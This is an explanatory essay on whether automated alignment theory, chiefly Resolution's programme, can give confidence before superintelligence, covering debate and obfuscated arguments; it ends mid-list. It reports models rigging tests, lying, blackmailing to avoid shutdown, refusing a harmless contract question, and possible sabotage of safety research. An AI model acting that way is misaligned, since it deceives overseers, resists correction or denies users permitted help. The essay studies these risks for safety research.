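# Could alignment theory and automated research catch up with superintelligence?

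## AI capability, safety understanding and the gap between them

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including where nobody can check what it does. For example, a misaligned coding agent asked to fix a program that fails a test might instead rewrite the test so that the failure no longer shows. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as a system that could outdo the best physicists, lawyers and chief executives at their own jobs. A chess engine doesn't qualify because it beats everyone at only one game. Nobody has announced a superintelligent system. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, thinks that one may arrive in the next few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then.

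Alignment does not simply improve along with capability, partly because of how developers train AI systems. Much of this training rewards a model for outputs that a judge, either a person or another model, rates highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that such methods rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist and formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, drew an analogy with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains against a judge weaker than itself can similarly get better at earning high ratings and worse at the task.

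Researchers approach the problem in two ways. Empirical alignment research means training and testing existing models to learn how they behave. Irving describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to express admiration for dictators. Alignment theory means using definitions, mathematical models and proofs to work out when a training method yields an aligned system. For instance, a theorist might try to prove that, under stated assumptions, a method becomes safe enough as training time and data grow. Both kinds of work contribute to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. One much-studied method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

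### The capability frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. In Carlsmith's framework, the aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range at every step up to superintelligence, and a gap opens when the frontier moves beyond that range.

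According to Carlsmith, a developer can extend its safety range, find out where that range ends, and avoid going past it. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of toxic slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime but only a weak flashlight to find it, and they must be willing to stand still until the way is clear. Finding the limit of the safety range deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a developer may be inside the range without good reason to think so, or outside it without noticing.

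Carlsmith calls the picture a toy model and lists what it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, which a single line cannot show, and safety comes in degrees. There are many developers, and one developer's caution does not protect anyone from another's carelessness. The picture also does not settle where the edge lies today. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can draw the edge far above the frontier or leave it out.

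AI labour can expand both the capability frontier and the safety range. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help to develop more capable systems, which are then better at the next round of research. In the safety loop, developers take the AI they can already use safely and apply it to alignment research, risk evaluation and defences such as computer security. This expands the safety range, so developers can safely use stronger AI for more of the same work. Things go well if the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capability loop. If AI does the capability research while alignment research still depends on human labour, Carlsmith expects the frontier to move beyond the safety range quickly, unless developers hold back a great deal.

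The capability loop has started. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This figure measures labour and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. In the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The safety loop has also started, in more modest forms. Carlsmith notes that AI systems already grade outputs during training, label the parts of neural networks and scan other models' reasoning for signs of cheating.

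The safety loop can do much more than this only if there is a period when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to overpower humanity. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot" and is unsure whether it exists or would last long enough to be useful. Some researchers reject the whole approach. On Carlsmith's reading, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment nonprofit, think AI labour will stay unsafe or unhelpful until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. They would halt frontier development and enhance human intelligence first.

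### Three meanings of "catching up"

In the most demanding sense of "catching up", developers have good reasons to expect that the first superintelligence will be aligned before anyone trains it. Resolution aims for this and calls it "a priori confidence". This standard requires reasons that other people can inspect, but not a proof about the actual system, and Resolution expects to settle well short of one. OpenAI's 2023 announcement treated convincing the machine learning and safety communities with evidence and arguments as part of solving the problem. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described the same ideal, in which a developer whose alignment process appears to succeed can be confident that it really did. But the post called adequate success in time unlikely, and said it was even less likely that anyone would know they had succeeded.

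Catching up can also mean that safety understanding improves as fast as capability does, but this doesn't make new systems safe if safety understanding starts out behind. For example, if the frontier stands at 70 on an invented scale, the safety range ends at 60, and both rise by ten points a year, safety research keeps pace but every new system is still unsafe. Even if the safety range starts out ahead, equal speed gives a developer safe systems only one generation at a time, and the developer may have no argument that the generation after next will be safe.

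The gap may instead close only because capability work slows down, which became a real possibility in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Amodei's September essay argued for pacing capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. How much slowing is enough depends on how far behind safety understanding is, and opinions on that differ widely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the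 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research.

From here on, "catching up" means having justified confidence before anyone trains the first superintelligence, unless otherwise stated. Slower capability work can give researchers more time to reach that point, but they still have to do the research.

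### How automating alignment research became a plan

The plan to have AI do much of that research predates the systems that might carry it out. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and then using the results to align more capable systems. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

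Leike started from the premise that people may be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. He argued that an AI system could help with the research without being smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and users would not need to extract all its knowledge, as long as some of its output was useful. Since the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, automation would let organisations make more progress by buying more computing power. Much of his case rested on the claim that evaluating an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one. If so, people could use AI to generate a million proposals and keep the best.

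Readers disputed that claim in the online discussion of Leike's post. One critic argued that selecting for proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer, because only a tiny share of the documents that would persuade a reader would also be right. A defender answered that the same argument would apply to human researchers. The defender said that judging work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, but not in fields that rest on complicated judgement, and that alignment lies somewhere in between. Leike granted that unaided humans would probably miss some bad proposals, but hoped that AI assistance would help them find the flaws.

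A different downside, named in the post itself, is that an automated researcher may already be speeding up capability work by the time it contributes much to alignment. Most of the time spent on empirical alignment research looks like ordinary machine learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. Leike answered that machine learning research was going to be automated anyway, so building an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall pace.

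OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To get there, it planned to develop a training method that works on tasks humans find hard to evaluate, check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

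The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had ever settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The episode provides little evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, because nobody tried it on the promised scale, but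 better evidence of how such research fares when it competes with products for the same chips.

The idea continued after the team ended. Resolution's version is the best developed, and it focuses on theory, where AI systems can produce proofs that a computer can check.

### What the leading laboratories rely on in 2026

Irving sums up the strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as some version of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. In character training, a developer tries to give a model good dispositions that carry over to new situations. Anthropic mostly explains values to the model and sets a few hard rules, while OpenAI writes many more rules and puts more weight on deference to humans. In scalable oversight, models help supervise their own training as they become more capable. Monitoring, which includes reading a model's written reasoning and looking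 inside its network, is meant to catch problems that the other two methods miss.

Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. Irving thinks the mixture could work but knows of no strong argument that it will keep working up to superintelligence, since all the laboratories' evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese report on the essay, Pachocki finds that good behaviour that developers reward in training tends to break down in situations the training did not cover, and that good behaviour that a model absorbs from human writing tends to break down under heavy optimisation. According to the same report, he concedes that there is still no satisfactory theory of how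 AI systems generalise, and that one is unlikely to come soon without the help of more powerful AI.

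## The argument and its premises

Irving describes Resolution's plan as a bet with three parts. First, Resolution will do alignment theory at scale. Irving said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the leading laboratories do hardly any. Second, it will bet heavily on AI systems doing a large share of the research. Third, it is betting that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because theory has proofs.

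A proof is either correct or not, so developers can train AI systems to write proofs, and users can discard the incorrect ones. AI systems do better at tasks like this than at tasks that require judgement, and Irving wants to use that difference to speed up theoretical work. He envisions people choosing the definitions and deciding how to model the situation, while AI systems generate conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

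A good result would identify an obstacle to some training method, then show by proof or small experiment that one algorithm overcomes the obstacle and another fails. He does not expect to give the laboratories a finished method, but they could then try to scale up the algorithm that works.

Resolution's founding post explains why experiments alone would not be enough. Developers can watch how a model behaves in training and in tests they design, but they have much less control over what it does on long tasks in the world, so they need some reason to expect good behaviour to carry over. One such reason would be a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, enough training and data bring the chance of unsafe behaviour below a level the developer chooses, such as one in a million. Theorists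 have proved guarantees of this kind for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks. Resolution wants proofs that hold under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than a guarantee for neural networks themselves. It then wants to move real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

Like Leike's proposal, the case for automation depends on filtering out bad results. A group that alternates between theory and experiment has two filters, since either a proof or a prediction can fail. Resolution's slogan is that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but the same post later acknowledges that the theorems will be about toy models, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce.

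Resolution gives two reasons for starting in 2026. Coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025 and can now run experiments, and frontier models have begun to do original mathematics. Its example is the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Resolution says that automated alignment is possible, "if not necessarily in time". The claim that it is possible is almost true by definition, because artificial general intelligence means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and alignment research is intellectual work. But this doesn't show that it will happen in time, because AI systems might become misaligned before they reach that level. Resolution adds that automated alignment may not come in time even if the AI systems are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing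 a hidden goal).

### An earlier statement of the argument

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from December 2024, argued much of this case a year and a half before Resolution did. Its author had the impression that people in AI safety considered theory promising only if superintelligence was a long way off. The post disputed this, arguing that AI abilities improve at different speeds and that formal mathematics would improve especially fast. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a formally written proof, which provides an unusually clean training signal. The author expected models to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months. For a while after that, the hard part would be asking good questions rather than solving them. The post said theorists had two or three months to prepare by agreeing on formal definitions and writing lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each.

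The forecast was early. Resolution treats 2026 as the year when AI systems became able to make real theoretical progress, and one reader of the 2024 post had already objected that the window could last several years. The author, then an undergraduate, also found that Lean's users had not yet formalised most of the objects that the questions were about, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity. Lean cannot help with a question until someone has written it in Lean's language, so the author started a project to define these objects, but it soon became too big for one person.

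### Resolution's people, money and portfolio

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in mid-June that researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute had teamed up with Timaeus, an alignment theory startup. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. Murfet had given up a tenured post to do this work. The institute's team had previously run the £30 million Alignment Project, where Irving says it bet on building up the field. At Resolution he is "pivoting more to the machines".

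The new organisation changed its name from Sequent to Resolution after two weeks. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend's formal verification startup had launched as Sequent about a month earlier. "Resolution" is also the name of a classic procedure for generating proofs in logic.

Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley. It set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and to prepare to raise at least ten times more if it could show that many automated investigations can run in parallel. It soon passed the initial goal. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder committed $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The money will pay for using AI models and running small and medium-sized experiments,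 but not for large training runs. Unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team, Resolution therefore doesn't have to compete with a company's products for chips. But it depends on a single funder for now, and on the laboratories for access to the strongest models.

The research is a portfolio because Resolution knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. This view is not peculiar to Resolution. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Irving listed six initial areas to 80,000 Hours:

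- Learning theory, which covers how training shapes what a network learns.
- Scalable oversight, including debate.
- Complexity theory, which can describe how a supervisor with little computing power relates to a system with a great deal.
- Personas, meaning clusters of traits that go together in a model's behaviour, and whether good clusters survive further training.
- Agent foundations, the attempt to build a general theory of minds that learn, modify themselves and deal with other agents.
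- Philosophy, for which Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* carried a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September.

If six bets each had a one-in-ten chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 47%. With the same individual odds, the chance would be lower here because several of these bets would fail together if theorems about simplified models turned out to be a poor guide to real networks.

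Resolution would answer that the areas also help one another. Game theory might show that a debate between two AI systems has a safe equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by leaving. That result is useless if ordinary training never reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory might show whether it does. Resolution argues for one large organisation mainly so that such exchanges happen often. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they can exchange ideas only a few times before it arrives. A large organisation can also pay for serious engineering and for the security that laboratories may demand before sharing their best models.

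Resolution admits that it may take experienced researchers away from other new groups. Another drawback is that it does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. To keep some advantages of small teams, it gives a few research directors wide freedom over direction, culture and hiring. It chose not to join an existing laboratory because its founders think that safety work inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that if they find only obstacles, they can say so more loudly from outside.

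The biggest change in research since the launch is a new agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as colleagues and says they will continue in the spirit of earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gillen thinks that most AI safety work, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying the race generally matters more. The team joined partly to try speeding up its research with AI, but Gillen is unsure how much that will help. These announcements are about staff and funding, so they are not yet evidence that automated theory works.

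### Seven premises

The list below reconstructs what must be true for automated theory to give people justified confidence before anyone trains the first superintelligence. Resolution itself does not set out its argument as a numbered list.

1. Theory can inform us about superintelligence before it exists. Irving's reason for believing this is that researchers can describe on paper a system far stronger than its supervisor, while they can run experiments only on systems that they have. The premise would be false if the dangerous features of superintelligence depended on details that nobody can anticipate. Repeated failures by theorists to predict how each new generation of models behaves would be early evidence of that.

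2. The results carry over to real networks. Resolution accepts that the assumptions of its theorems may not strictly hold in practice, so it needs the conclusions to survive when the assumptions are only roughly true. The clearest counterexample would be a method that is provably safe in the simplified model and still goes wrong in real training, even after engineers have matched the assumptions as closely as they can. One such case might lead to a better model. A long run of them would refute the premise.

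3. Machines can produce checkable results at scale. The results have to bear on alignment, and success on famous mathematical problems does not guarantee this. If AI systems kept solving problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, but made little headway on alignment because so few of its questions are in that form, the premise would fail. There is also some looseness in the word "checkable". The 2024 post insisted on formal verification, because the models of the time tended to hide flaws in proofs that they could not finish. Resolution plans for models to do high-level *informal* mathematics, which a proof assistant cannot check until someone formalises it.

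4. People and AI systems can make the uncheckable judgements well enough. Someone still has to decide which theorem is worth proving and which definition captures the real problem. This takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, definitions and experiments are worth pursuing. Resolution grants that current models have less of it than the best human researchers, and hopes to gather data from experts that will help models improve. It also points to the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* for reasons to worry. Suppose that experts regularly approved automated research that later proved wrong or irrelevant, and that more careful review did not help. That would refute the premise.

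5. The AI researchers can be relied on. A scheming system could withhold its best ideas, or steer people towards theorems that are true and useless. A proof assistant reduces the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but it offers no protection against a bad choice of what to prove. The founding post has little on this point beyond a plan to have models from different families check each other's work. The premise would fail if capable models turned out to sabotage safety research in ways that reviewers miss. Since undetected sabotage is hard to observe directly, the evidence would probably have to come from experiments in which researchers plant a saboteur and see whether reviewers catch it.

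6. Safety gains at least as much from automation as capability does. Irving himself supplies a reason for doubt, which is that developers can measure capability and improve it by trial and error. The hope is that proofs give safety researchers something comparable to aim at. It would count against the premise if the same AI systems kept shortening the time to each new capability advance while the main open problems in alignment stayed open. Gillen had a related worry before joining, that Resolution's automation work might itself improve AI capabilities. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid research of that kind.

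7. Enough calendar time remains. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, although he says it could be ten. His hope is that the mathematics is shallow. A good way of modelling fast, heuristic reasoning might take six months or a year to find, whereas decades of deep theory-building would come too late. The arrival of superintelligence before the theory would refute this premise beyond dispute. A more useful warning would be several years' worth of automated effort that produced many theorems and no agreement on the basic definitions.

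The full conclusion is fragile because it needs all seven premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 21%. The 80% figure is invented, and the premises do affect one another. A slowdown in capability work would make the seventh premise much easier to satisfy, but it would not correct a misleading theorem.

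Some people reject the conclusion without singling out one premise. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

The programme could still be useful even if it failed at its main aim. If theorists showed that every known version of a training method fails under realistic assumptions, developers would have a reason to slow down, even if no one knew how to fix the method. This benefit depends on the theory being right about real systems, but not on anyone finishing a solution before superintelligence arrives. Irving wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes, and he points out that complexity theorists already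 do. Some of the best-known results about P versus NP, the field's central open problem, show that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle it.

### How the argument differs from its neighbours

The laboratories also plan to automate alignment research, but mainly by automating experiments. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls empirical research the most obvious fit for the abilities AI systems are now gaining. He distinguishes it from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and from the direct work of making a particular system more aligned.

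Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* shows how much experiments can achieve when a score is available. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the early model's alignment scores came close to those of Anthropic's released models. The best solution used just over 2,000 training examples. In its fuller report, Anthropic says the automated method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

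This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. But people had already chosen the ten kinds of failure and the tests for them, so Sonnet 5 had a score to raise. Resolution objects that success at this kind of task may be weak evidence about systems that nobody can test yet. Supporters of the laboratories' approach don't need the first two premises, which concern theory, but without them they need another reason to think that results on today's models will hold for superintelligence.

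The case for leaving theory to humans alone assumes that theory is informative and carries over to real networks. It does not depend on trusting AIs to do research or on whether automation favours capability. Its drawback is that human research is slow. Irving thinks that alignment has been a field for 25 years at most, and that for most of that time few people worked on it and they tried only a couple of approaches. This leaves room for easy discoveries, but a human field that grows at an academic pace could need decades to make them. Gillen's preference for delay makes sense on this view, because slow research needs extra time more than anything else.

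A stricter position is that nobody should build superintelligence without a full proof that it is safe. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new nonprofit, leans in this direction. Its founders include cryptographers who want to specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms that people can analyse before deployment. Even RESI seeks guarantees under explicit assumptions, not proof about everything a system might do.

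Resolution does not require a full proof either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people will not be able to specify a superintelligence's goals exactly until it is too late. He hopes they won't have to, because a model that is close enough to good will help train its successors to be better. If the goals do have to be specified exactly, he said, "we're not going to make it".

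## Theory as evidence about systems not yet built

The first premise matters only if experiments on today's models at some point stop being a good guide to how a superintelligence will behave. Otherwise, nobody would need theory to predict that behavior. Irving expects the experiments to become a poor guide when models become more capable than the people who supervise them.

### Why the evidence may stop extrapolating

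Developers mostly train models on work that people can judge, and the evidence that models behave tolerably comes from that kind of work. Models may behave differently on work that nobody can judge. "None of the data you have is on that distribution," Irving told 80,000 Hours.

The Go program that trains only against one weak opponent shows how such a change could go unnoticed. Its win rate against that opponent keeps rising, which looks like steady progress, and its bad habits show only when a strong player faces it. Irving, once a solid amateur, found that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. He says AlphaGo's developers had a similar problem. After training against itself, a version of the program had an apparently superhuman rating, and then a human beat it easily. The developers found the problem because they had a strong human to test the program, but nobody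 will have a stronger player to test a superintelligence.

Irving also thinks current models are too weak to show some of the problems. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but models that debate each other lose accuracy after a few turns, so researchers can learn little about long debates by testing today's models.

### The case that good behaviour carries over

Irving and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. According to Irving, Amodei thought that if a developer trains a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scales it up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving expected a discontinuity somewhere between human level and superintelligence, and saw no guarantee that the model would generalise the right way across it.

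His distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it wrote racist poems. His interviewer replied that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a model capable enough to be dangerous would understand that a rule against racism covers poems. Irving answered that Claude Fable had refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This example doesn't answer the objection well, because overcaution is a different kind of failure, and Irving accepts that generalisation may well improve as models do. A better answer might be that a very capable model will probably know what its developers meant by a rule, but may have learned to act on something else.

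Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, has stronger evidence for the optimistic side. His January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he was nervous because developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The first models to result from this shift behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which he says has not held up.

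Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit. One model puts the model being tested into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model scores the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Simple remedies worked well. When Anthropic added some training data to counter harmful behaviour by agents, such behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests.

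Models might behave well in an audit because they recognise it as a test. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and that the model ended up less suspicious and better behaved. If it had behaved well only because it suspected a test, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains little of the improvement, though he does not vouch for other companies' models.

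These results are evidence against one fear, that heavy reinforcement learning would make models deceptive faster than developers could correct them. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, as Leike points out. He calls present-day alignment "easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what models produce, and he describes the alignment of superhuman systems as unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, also holds that most current models are pretty well aligned and that the hard part is still to come.

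Leike's optimism depends on not having to align superintelligence in one step. As in 2022, he wants to build an automated researcher while people can still check its work, and then leave the harder problem to it. People would have to extrapolate less, but the automated researcher would still have to learn about systems that do not exist yet. If each generation of models instead supervises a slightly stronger one, somebody has to know whether small errors shrink or grow over many generations. Irving hopes they shrink but thinks either could happen.

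### Ways to study a system before it exists

By "buying the future", Irving means learning from a present-day stand-in for superintelligence. Laboratories mostly study their newest models, which are real systems but have not yet undergone the change that worries him. Researchers can also design small experiments that make a future obstacle appear early, for example by giving two debaters information that the judge lacks, so that a gap in knowledge stands in for a gap in intelligence. The remaining option is to write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out what follows.

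The value of a small experiment depends on guessing correctly which obstacle matters, and a mathematical model leaves out whatever its author failed to think of. Irving is encouraged by physics, where engineers can use a theory of steel beams without a theory of the atoms inside them. He hopes for a similarly coarse theory of fast, heuristic reasoning that would hold whatever the network's architecture. The comparison is limited because engineers could test their theory by loading real beams until they broke, while alignment researchers can't test systems that haven't been built.

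Nobody has such a theory yet. Irving's test case is an imaginary AI with a large stock of superintelligent rules of thumb. Theorists would like to prove, even in a toy setting, that some method of scalable oversight works reliably on it, but Irving says they currently cannot do this for any method in use.

### The 2018 debate theorem

Debate is a fair test of whether theory can provide evidence about systems not yet built, because theorists started work on it when AI systems could barely hold a conversation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems against each other. Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

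Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a point the judge can settle. The judge hears only some of the considerations for and against each place, but if both debaters are strong, the line of argument they chose to pursue is evidence about all the ones they didn't.

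The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving illustrates this with Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted bills containing clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after they had voted. An equally skilled opponent would have pointed them out before the vote.

The theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "feasible". On its own, such a judge can settle only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If an AI gives it an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. Each extra round of objection and reply lets it settle harder questions. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of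 the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't check that by hand, so Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a wrong count. After about 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has to do only some addition and one easy test, and Alice can win only if her original total was right.

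The proof takes a few lines, because a textbook result already describes PSPACE problems as games of alternating moves. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". They assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes, and they said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people and real AI systems.

One small experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was a small neural network. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, it sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, however. Without that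 rule, the judge sided with the honest program 74.4% of the time.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, led tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the aim was to let evaluators get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

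*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters soon found tricks and researchers changed the rules to stop them, until the debaters found a trick that no new rule could stop. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers imposed a fixed structure of claims and objections. They also let opponents cross-examine a debater's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, because debaters were making vague statements and reinterpreting them later.

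Suppose that a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater can tell which step it is, though the honest one knows that the conclusion is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and has to check 90 steps for a 90% chance. A sound argument of 100 steps looks almost the same, since every step that the judge checks holds up. The judge therefore cannot reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw without rejecting sound ones too.

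Arguments like this are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent has to work out whether A is true to know which. The debater can then defend each of the two statements with the same trick, which makes four statements, of which one is false. Seven rounds produce 128 statements. The human debaters did something similar in ordinary language, and Barnes and Christiano thought this could be done for every physics question they had studied.

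The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limits, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the computing power they have. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one side writes out a whole proof of feasible length and the other checks it using some random choices. This removes much of debate's appeal, because debate was supposed to handle arguments too long for anyone to write out. The restriction also excludes a lot of real expertise. A physicist may be sure of an answer because a certain approach has worked on many similar problems, but be unable to turn that experience into steps that a layperson could check.

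Irving thinks the same problem threatens every form of scalable oversight, including methods in which a model criticises its own work against written principles. He gives the problem "a pretty good shot" of appearing as models approach superintelligence.

### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists first avoided the problem by having debaters write out their arguments in full. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol under which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win if it supplies a complete argument that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains why this is often impossible. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that people cannot follow, when a version they could follow would be too long for the AI to produce.

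Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced another approach a year later. It gives the debaters different jobs, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out in detail:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
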